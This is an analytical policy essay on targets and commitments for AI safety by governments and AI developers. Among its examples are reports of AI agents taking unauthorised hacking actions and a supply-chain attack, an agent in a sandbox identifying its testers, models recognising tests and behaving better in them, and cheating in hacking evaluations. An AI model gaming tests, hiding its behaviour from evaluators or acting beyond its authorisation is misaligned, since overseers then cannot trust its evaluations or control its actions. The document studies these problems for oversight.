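A government that runs models has the same responsibility. AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine test of hacking skills. It later examined why one model, Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). AISI can be held to a target for containing the models it tests, though it cannot promise that companies will contain theirs.

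Developers can't wait for incidents like these to learn how a model behaves, so they give it chances to misbehave in tests and count how often it does. The count is misleading if the model recognises the tests and behaves better in them. In an experiment published in April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who its human operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

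A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently in it. But suppose a model would take a harmful action at 2% of real opportunities and never in a test it recognises. If it recognises half the tests, testers will record a rate of 1%. If the next version recognises nine tests in ten, they will record 0.2%. Judged by a target based on the recorded rate, the model would appear to have improved fivefold, but it would be as dangerous as before. Volkswagen had to install software to detect the emissions test, whereas a model could learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it.

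Anthropic also refuses to give guarantees because future models may be increasingly able to "detect and manipulate testing", although it expects to be able to keep showing that its models will not carry out catastrophic sabotage.

Tests can mislead in other ways too. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking skills, so a high score may partly reflect shortcuts. It also found that agents' measured abilities change when testers let them use more computing power, so two honest testers could publish different results for the same model.

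Developers can recover some of the missing information by comparing a model's behaviour in tests with records of its real work, and by studying its internal workings, which Anthropic plans to make part of its assessments. Outside testers can do this only as far as the developer lets them.

Results are still worth checking. Anthropic will commission outsiders about once a year to review whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but the review will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review could find every step complete even if the steps had little effect, as in the BetterBirth trial. The policy also provides for outside experts to examine the reasoning in the company's risk reports, but requires this only in some cases, such as when a report covers models that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information.

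### Released weights, other companies' products and the whole industry

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. They alone decide whether to publish, but afterwards they cannot ban a user, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. The main safeguards left are those built into the weights, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that such filtering was effective in models that work with proteins, but that its effect might not survive *fine-tuning* (further training by someone who has the weights).

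Open models also limit what other developers can achieve. AISI found that recent open models matched the hacking skills of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Even if a closed developer blocked every attempt to misuse its model for hacking, attackers could get similar help from an open model about half a year later. Defenders can use that delay to fix weaknesses. According to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), two British pilot projects helped to find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in government systems. Because the government owns those systems, it can accept a target for the number of weaknesses left in them, regardless of who released the model an attacker uses.

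Developers have less control over harm that occurs through other companies' products. If a hospital uses a model to summarise patients' records and a doctor acts on a mistake in a summary, the developer may see the summary but not what happened to the patient. The hospital decides whether staff check summaries, and health regulators can require these checks. The developer could sensibly set targets for the model's error rate on such tasks and for how quickly the developer corrects reported faults.

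Dividing responsibility after an accident requires finding out which part failed, as in Holmström's example of the machine and the repairman. Britain is funding some of this work through a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists £40 million for the unit.

No developer controls the total risk across the industry. Suppose five developers each create a 1% chance of catastrophe a year, for a combined chance of about 4.9%. A developer that eliminated its own risk would lower the total only to about 3.9%. Anthropic argues that a careful developer could make the world less safe by pausing alone, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It therefore separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot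 commit to following alone.

Anthropic is right that it doesn't control the total. But every developer can make the same convenient argument. In the example, each developer still has a great deal of control over its own 1% and can be held responsible for it.

A government can set rules for every developer in its territory, which no company can do, but most leading developers are in the United States and China. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes Britain's international leverage as limited, because Britain lacks the United States' direct influence over the AI industry and the EU's power to shape markets. A British target for worldwide AI risk would therefore fail the first test of a public body's target, which is whether the body can change the result.

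### What government AI bodies promise and deliver

AISI's stated purpose is to build an understanding of advanced AI risks "to inform governments so they can keep the public safe". This fits its limited control over results and is close to New Zealand's old division, with the institute responsible for outputs and ministers for the outcome.

Nearly all the results the institute reports are inputs and outputs. It has about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and the October 2026 budget added £120 million. *Our 2025 year in review*, by the institute's director (Beaumont, 2025), lists ten achievements, including tests of more than 30 advanced models, dozens of weaknesses found while working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and exercises to prepare officials for a crisis.

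AISI only partly controls even these outputs. It credits some of its work on safeguards to access that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it, including tools and details that are not public. If developers stopped cooperating, AISI could end up testing fewer models before release, however well its staff worked. The number of models tested is also weak evidence of whether the tests made anyone safer. AISI could instead publish the share of leading models it tested before release and the share of serious weaknesses that developers fixed within a month. The second figure would depend partly on the developers, but it would show whether they act on what AISI finds.

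DSIT, the British department that contains AISI, has no adequate measure of the outcome. Its priority outcome "technology you can trust" covers the institute's work, but the only key indicator for it in the department's annual report (DSIT, 2026) is the percentage of adults who say they have experienced potentially harmful content or behaviour online in a four-week period. That figure would hardly change if a developer lost its weights or a model became able to help make a biological weapon. DSIT says it is updating its indicators to fit its revised outcomes more closely.

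The American counterpart was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until it was recently renamed. The tasks listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are again mostly outputs, such as guidelines, voluntary agreements with developers, and evaluations of abilities that could threaten national security. By May 2026, according to ExecutiveGov, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. This count can't be compared with AISI's 30 models, since one model can go through several evaluations. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that evaluators could see what the models could do. An opinion column, Mint's *AI oversight*, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year.

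The American centre also has some outcome goals. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) included "Protect U.S. AI from adversaries" among its focus areas, with no measure or date. This presumably includes preventing the theft of weights, which the centre cannot do without the developers and the intelligence agencies.

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, depends less on developers' goodwill than AISI does because it enforces a law. The Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, require access to evaluate the model, and fine a developer that refuses. The AI Office therefore has more control than AISI over whether it meets a target for completed evaluations. What happens after an evaluation still depends largely on the developer, so the AI Office, like AISI, would need to track how many of the problems it finds are gone when it retests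 the model.

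## The promises AI developers have made and whether they were kept

Governments depend on AI developers for many safety results, but for years they had few legal powers over the developers, so they asked for promises. Developers have also made some promises unprompted. Nearly all the promises of both kinds concern inputs, processes and outputs, which the companies control. A company that breaks one usually faces nothing worse than bad publicity.

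### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on *alignment* (making AI systems act as people intend) for future systems far more capable than humans. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years.

This percentage is hard to check because it could mean very different amounts of computing power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by then. The team might get 20,000 chips for all four years. Or it might get as much computing as 20,000 chips do in one year, spread over four years, which is 5,000 chips at a time. Either amount would become a smaller share of the company's computing power as the company grew. If the number of chips doubled every year, OpenAI would have 800,000 after three years, and the team would have 2.5% of them on the first reading and 0.6% on the second.

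In May 2024 Fortune reported that the team's share had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Outsiders learned of the shortfall mainly from people who had seen it. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, had just resigned and written that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". Sutskever left too, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after founding it.

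*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, called for a larger share, asking big technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. A share of the current budget grows with the company, while a share of the chips a company had secured by one date stays fixed. But the company would still decide what counts as safety research. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer and also easier to sell. A company that spent 25% of its budget on such training and 10% on research with no commercial value could report spending 35% on safety.

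Neither figure would show whether the research worked. An input target may still be reasonable for alignment, because nobody yet knows which methods will work on systems more capable than people. Such a pledge is worth little unless the company fixes its definition of safety research in advance and lets an outsider see the accounts.

### Promises to the White House

Seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Most of the commitments concern processes. The companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangers (*red-teaming*), share information about risks, guard unreleased model weights, reward people who report flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, and study risks to society. They also promised an output, public reports on what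 their models can and cannot do. Finally, they said they would use AI on problems such as climate change.

The July version covered only models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4. Taken literally, this meant that a company that stayed slightly behind the leaders had promised nothing about its own models. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

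*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the text of the commitments, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from its own staff. A company scored a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Leaks and news reports did not count.

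The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The top six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Each of the 16 companies was scored on three indicators, so 17% means about eight points out of a possible 48. Eleven companies scored zero.

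A score of zero is hard to interpret, because the companies had promised to guard their model weights but not to tell the public how, and a detailed account could help thieves. Wang and colleagues also point out that some signatories largely do not develop models, so the promise barely applied to them. The scores for public reporting are more informative, because a company that published nothing broke its promise to report.

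A company could earn a point for advancing AI safety research by documenting that it had done some, regardless of quality. Many companies would probably have red-teamed their models without promising to. Like Ontario hospitals' reports of their surgical checklist use, the study's scores therefore measure published evidence of compliance, not how much safer the promises made anyone.

Wang and colleagues blame much of this on the design of the commitments, since nobody had to monitor or report on them. They recommend that companies publish what they did about each part of a promise, for example six months after making it. They also want future promises to specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them.

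In September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint a committee of independent directors to oversee it all. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting with President Trump but did not sign. Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

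The accord comes close to an outcome target where it says that companies should ensure their models do not hack into or access technical systems in unintended ways. It followed reports that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into other companies' systems. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not set up a common auditor or specify a single testing method, so two companies could pass very different audits. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, those auditors will have the same reason to be lenient as auditors of American oil platforms.

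Anthropic has gone further on access for outsiders. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company promised earlier that autumn to let independent evaluators work inside it with access much like an employee's, and that they have started. Outsiders can confirm this with the evaluators, but they had no similar way to check OpenAI's 20% pledge.

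### The Seoul commitments and the frameworks that followed

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 organisations promised the British and South Korean governments that each would publish a *safety framework*, a policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which set the next summit, in France, as the deadline. Publishing a framework is an output that anyone can check.

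The text groups the rest of the promises under three "outcomes": companies manage risks effectively, are accountable, and are suitably open with outsiders. By the definitions used here, most of these promises are process targets, such as assessing risks before deploying a model, assigning responsibilities, and explaining how outsiders take part.

Under one clause, each company would set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below them. This is stricter than a promise to run tests, because a company that had run every test perfectly could still have to stop. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them.

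*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research organisation SaferAI, found that 12 companies had published frameworks, so at least four of the 16 original signatories had not. It scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

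Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the best score any company had reached on each criterion. A company that adopted all of these best practices would score 54%, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes and checks decisions | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Measuring risks against limits | 17% | 39% |

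The peer ceiling helps rebut the excuse that a promise is impractical, since some competitor has already made it. It is weaker evidence that one company could make all the promises at once. A small developer might manage detailed limits on risk or a large audit department, but not both.

No company had promised the remaining 46%. No framework scored above 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, and most scored near zero on looking for dangers that nobody has listed yet. Whether developers should reach 100% depends on whether one accepts the benchmark. It comes from an earlier proposal whose first author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the assessment. Stelling and colleagues say low scores may be natural in such a young field.

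Many frameworks say that the company "may consider" a step as drastic as pausing development, or will take it "as appropriate". An outsider can't prove that a company broke a promise to consider something. Counting broken promises would therefore tend to make companies with vague frameworks look more reliable than companies with precise ones.

The assessment covers only documents, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. A company could write a good policy and ignore it, or take precautions that it never wrote down. It could also raise its score by adding sentences to its policy without changing what it does. Documents are arguably still worth scoring because staff, investors and regulators can hold a company to a written promise, but may never learn of an unwritten practice.

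Nobody can yet test whether a high score predicts low risk. Even with an accurate measure of each developer's risk, there are only twelve companies to compare, so a correlation would have to exceed about 0.58 to be distinguishable from chance. The correlation between American hospitals' process scores and patient survival was only about 0.24.

### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A safeguard that a developer installs is also an output, and its effect can sometimes be measured. In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights anyone can now download. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it is the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training. The model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during this training. Moonshot attributed this to security material in the general training data and to some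 practice tasks that concerned security (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It removed both from the training of the version it planned to release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

It then compared that version with one trained without the removal. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

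| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

The safeguard worked, but it offset only about a sixth of the 57-point gain since K3. A before-and-after comparison would not have shown its effect, because the score rose from one release to the next. Moonshot could see the effect only because it had a version without the safeguard. The evaluations of Ontario's checklist and New Zealand's breath tests had no equivalent comparison.

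How effective the safeguard looks depends on the measure. The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker can try more times. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, the removal would have cut the chance of success per attempt from about 54% to 42%, compared with 13% for K3. The released model would then succeed 89% of the time with four attempts and 94% with five, so one or two extra attempts would make up for the safeguard. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so extra attempts would help less, but they take an attacker little effort.

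The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* quotes Moonshot's stated aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot did not promise to make the model bad at hacking, and it has a good case that it met its narrower aim. The model scored 74.7 on ExploitBench, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100, according to a comparison published by the Chinese news site IT之家, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, including those who maintain old software that rarely gets a security review.

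However, a limit that depends on competitors rises whenever they improve. Stelling and colleagues found the same weakness in several frameworks and warn that standards across the industry could fall together. The comparison also does not account for the fact that Moonshot cannot control the weights once people have downloaded them. K3.1 Pro did extend the frontier among open models on at least one outside measure. Colville, in *Closing in on Mythos 5*, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave the model the highest cybersecurity score of any open-weight model and found that it refused none of the questions on safety grounds. Colville concludes that removing dangerous data slows the growth of cybersecurity abilities but does not stop it while general coding skill keeps improving.

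Outsiders can now test the released model, but they cannot repeat the comparison that shows what the safeguard achieved, because only Moonshot has the other version. These figures also do not show how many attacks the removal will prevent, which depends on what attackers could get from other models and whether they retrain the downloaded weights to restore the missing skills.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

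On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. The delay of at least six weeks was meant to "improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment" (quoted in Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). No incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (WPXI) reports that the company will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

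Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which models the speed of AI development, estimated that six weeks without pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay is so short because the rest of the company's research continues.

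Amodei called a six-week delay substantial, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That can be true even if the delay does little for safety. A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it, but the world would get dangerous AI only a few days later. As with security budgets, how much a company gives up for a safety measure is a poor guide to how much risk the measure removes.

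Anthropic also announced a rule that got less attention but may slow development more. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research into making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to this throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress that he expects, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that superintelligence would arrive 37 days later. These estimates are not independent, because both come from the AI Futures Project's model. Both also assume that AI will speed up its own development, which nobody has yet been able to check.

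The forecast of two to three days measures how long the delay postponed dangerous capabilities, but Anthropic's stated aims for the delay were security and alignment. If six weeks of extra work made the weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if it didn't postpone dangerous capabilities at all. If the work achieved little, the public may have gained almost nothing beyond those few days.

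Most of what Anthropic has published about that work describes inputs and outputs. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and has fixed over 18,000 security issues. The last number is impressive, but its significance depends on how many issues remain and how many could have let a thief reach the weights. Anthropic could show more by publishing how often hired intruders reached the weights before and after the delay, without revealing their methods.

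Outsiders have trouble checking even the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin. It accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The prospectus is better evidence than an essay, but it also means the company had decided on the delay weeks before presenting it as a step towards regulation.

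Fortune (2026) reported that after an earlier slowdown at Anthropic, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing" across all the leading developers instead of occasional decisions by one. A fixed delay, such as the 14 days, is more predictable than one that lasts until the company is satisfied. But it is not much easier to verify, because alignment and security research is exempt and Anthropic decides which research qualifies.

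### Why some promises were easier to drop

The published frameworks were the easiest to check because each promise had a date and produced a document. A computing budget should be just as easy to count, but the counting happens inside the company. Outsiders' ability to check a promise has therefore depended more on whether keeping it produced evidence they could see than on whether it concerned an input, a process or an output.

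The same difference helps explain which promises lapsed with little notice. OpenAI's pledge required it to keep allocating chips for four years, and no visible event marked when it fell short. The White House commitments were to last until laws covered the same issues. President Biden's executive order on AI ended with the change of government, but nobody cancelled the commitments, and nobody was responsible for checking whether companies still followed them.

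Frameworks can also weaken through revision. At Seoul, the companies agreed to publicly explain the reasons for any change in their approach. Stelling and colleagues found that some later versions had weaker or less specific commitments without a clear justification, and that outsiders need a log of changes to tell a sensible update from a retreat. After their study, Anthropic replaced a limit on risk with published goals and reports, but the change was public enough for people to debate it.

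Very few of these promises gave outsiders an estimate of how much a safeguard reduced a danger. Moonshot gave one by publishing scores with and without its safeguard, which made it look worse than if it had only announced that it had removed the dangerous data. Maier suggests that other developers could be asked for the same comparison. It would be especially easy for classifiers and other filters, because a developer can switch them off for a test without training a second model.

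## Anthropic's change from a limit on risk to published goals and reports

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy limited the risk that the company's own models could pose and promised a pause if the company could not stay within the limit. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the limit with plans, public goals and regular reports, over which it has almost complete control. This is the clearest case of a developer shifting its targets from outcomes towards its own actions, because both versions and the company's reasons are public. The change also matters beyond Anthropic. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a blog post for the research organisation GovAI, that the policy was the first of its kind and that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones.

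### The old limit and its escape clause

The early policy required a matching set of safeguards for each capability threshold, such as a model's ability to help people with basic technical training make a biological weapon. Anthropic called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3, for example, includes classifiers, access controls and defences against theft. If a model was going to reach a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training or delay the release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels".

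That limit was an outcome commitment because it concerned the harm the models might do. The safeguards were outputs. Most of the other commitments concerned process, such as testing models at set intervals and appointing an officer responsible for the policy.

Anthropic's limit on risk was vaguer than it looked. The company put no number on "acceptable" risk and judged for itself whether a model had crossed a threshold. America's nuclear regulator set numerical safety goals but decided not to make them licensing requirements, partly because nobody could calculate the risk precisely. The force of Anthropic's limit came from the promised pause, which the company could always carry out.

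The process commitments were much easier to check because they were specific enough for Anthropic to tell when it had broken them. In October 2024, the company listed on its policy page where it had fallen short in the first year (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In one field, the tests had not been designed to show the safety margin the policy required. The company judged that none of this had made its models much more dangerous, and it relaxed some of the rules, such as by testing every six months instead of every three.

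The October 2024 revision also made the policy less about the company's own actions. Anthropic replaced detailed lists of safeguards with overall standards and called the new requirements "more outcome-focused". In less than three years, the policy went from something like a prescriptive rule to something like a performance-based one, and then, in 2026, to a management-based rule that the company applies to itself.

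The pause always had an exception. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception to cases where another developer had passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, and it would acknowledge the overall risk and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund conclude that all the commitments were conditional in principle. Even so, a company with a clear lead could not have used the exception, because a rival had to be at or near the threshold.

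### Plans, goals and reports

Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. At each threshold, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Protection against theft by most state hackers (RAND's SL4) is now one of the industry recommendations, and Anthropic has not promised to reach it alone. Version 3.0 did not lower any safeguard already in place.

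| | 2023 to 2025 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Keep the risk from its own models acceptable, and pause if it can't | Only promises that depend on what competitors do |
| Output | Have stronger safeguards ready before a model crosses a threshold | Keep the present safeguards or better ones; publish a roadmap and Risk Reports |
| Process | Test models at set intervals | Assess risks every three to six months; hire outsiders to check procedures about once a year |

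The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes these as public goals that the company will openly grade, "not hard commitments". Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot reach it.

Anthropic has graded several of its goals as met. By April 2026 it had launched a set of unconventional security research projects and written an internal report on how keeping data differently could improve its safeguards. In October it announced that its own testing now found jailbreaks at least as well as everyone in its public reward programmes combined, nearly three months before the target date. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* explains that the company built an automated system and compared it with the programmes it had run since April to test its biological weapons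 classifiers. Meeting this goal is far more informative about safety than launching a project.

Risk Reports cover all the models Anthropic has released and some that it uses only internally. For each kind of catastrophe, the company must estimate the risk left after its safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. It must acknowledge a significant risk even when other developers' models add more. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that others already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, must approve the report.

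The second report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August. In it, Anthropic uses eight claims to argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. The report also lists ways the argument could fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and it contains Claude's own review of the assessment.

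According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low" and disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. Under either the old policy or the new one, the company could have reported its safeguards as installed during those months. A duty to re-examine the safeguards every few months at least gives the company chances to find such gaps and makes them awkward to hide.

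The policy requires an outside review only in narrow cases, but since version 3.2 the Trust can also request one. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August report. However, Anthropic had invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review the chapters on automated research in both reports.

In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic's first report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. At the time, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public version.

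### Promises that depend on competitors

The promise to delay survives in two of three scenarios:

- Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
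- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it matches their precautions.
- There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The old policy began with strict safeguards and allowed exceptions if competitors were careless, whereas the new one begins with weaker safeguards and adds to them if competitors are careful or far behind. When Anthropic doesn't know what its competitors are doing, the starting safeguards stay in place, and the company concedes that it will often not know. If it had four relevant competitors, all of them careful, and a 50% chance of getting strong evidence about each, it would have evidence on all four only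 about 6% of the time. The promise to add safeguards when competitors are careful would therefore rarely take effect, even if all of them were.

The first scenario is also hard to satisfy. American developers are often only a few months apart, and a competitor that close behind will arguably have such a model "soon".

Four revisions followed version 3.0. Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it. Changes in the others included giving the Trust its new powers and redefining two thresholds. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. The August report was the latest entry on the policy page when Zinner (2026) checked it in November for *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

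### Why Anthropic gave up the limit

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. It also expects that it would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy if it paused alone.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, emphasised how much work even ASL-3 security had taken and argued that protection against the most capable states is not yet possible. Under the old policy, a company that reached a high enough threshold without such protection might have had to stop for years while its competitors continued.

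Karnofsky also argued that nobody knows enough to choose binding commitments wisely. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, sums up this defence and replies that anyone could use it to avoid a binding commitment. Both have a point. Anthropic's earlier rules did include tests and margins that turned out to be impractical, but that is a better reason to change a rule after learning something specific than to have no limit at all.

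One reason for the change was that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Suppose, with invented figures, that a declaration would lead to a pause costing $10 billion. If the company instead calls the evidence inconclusive, there is a 20% chance that outsiders will later show it was wrong, which would cost it $20 billion in lost trust and business. That is an expected cost of $4 billion, less than the cost of the pause. If a declaration triggers only $1 billion of security work and reporting, declaring is cheaper.

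Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

Under the old policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to publish a case that it had reduced the resulting risks to acceptable levels. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that point, but admitted that ruling it out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed this threshold and kept only a higher one. Outsiders cannot tell whether the burden of meeting the old requirement influenced the February decision, and that doubt is a drawback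 of letting a company judge its own threshold.

Anthropic reduced the incentive to avoid declaring that a model had crossed the threshold by weakening the consequence of declaring it. It could instead have kept the consequence and let someone else make the judgement, much as a separate statistics agency, rather than the central bank, publishes the inflation figure. Anthropic replies that no well-established organisations exist to review such judgements. This reply was stronger in February than in November, because by November METR had reviewed two reports with access to unpublished data.

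### The threshold Anthropic declared in November

The threshold for automated AI research was the first real test of the new incentives. Under version 3.4, it is met if either the company's models could replace its whole research staff at competitive cost, or AI progress is at least twice as fast as it was without much help from AI, plausibly in large part because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further.

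Doubling the speed of progress means making two years of progress in one. In the company's example, models normally improve each year as much as they would from nine times the computing power. At double the speed, they would improve as much in a year as they would from 9 × 9, or 81, times the computing power.

In August Anthropic reported an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2". According to Zinner, METR calculated that figures in the private version of the report implied 1.97. In the company's example, a factor of 1.97 instead of 2 means 76 times instead of 81, a difference far too small to measure reliably. METR later estimated the acceleration at about 1.3 to 3, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic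 risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, and did not consider its newest released model to have met the threshold by itself.

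Anthropic made a declaration before the evidence forced it to, as we would expect from the argument about incentives, since a declaration now had few consequences for the company. But Anthropic was also about to sell shares, and a misleading prospectus carries legal risk. METR had also just said publicly that the threshold might already have been crossed. Any of these could have been enough to prompt the declaration, so the episode is only weak evidence that the rewrite made Anthropic more candid.

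Anthropic had also adjusted the definition twice that year. The second change took effect a week before the date the August assessment was based on. It excluded the case where AI tools make progress much faster than it would be without them but the overall pace is steady or slowing. Anthropic says the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace does not suggest. That is reasonable, but the same company still writes the definition, measures the result and decides what follows.

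The plan for this threshold lists things Anthropic controls: ambitious security research, central logs of its AI development, systematic alignment assessments, better internal testing, and reports with outside review. It does not include a pause. The old policy had a similar threshold, which called for security against state hackers. By mid-November the company was still "evaluating the implications".

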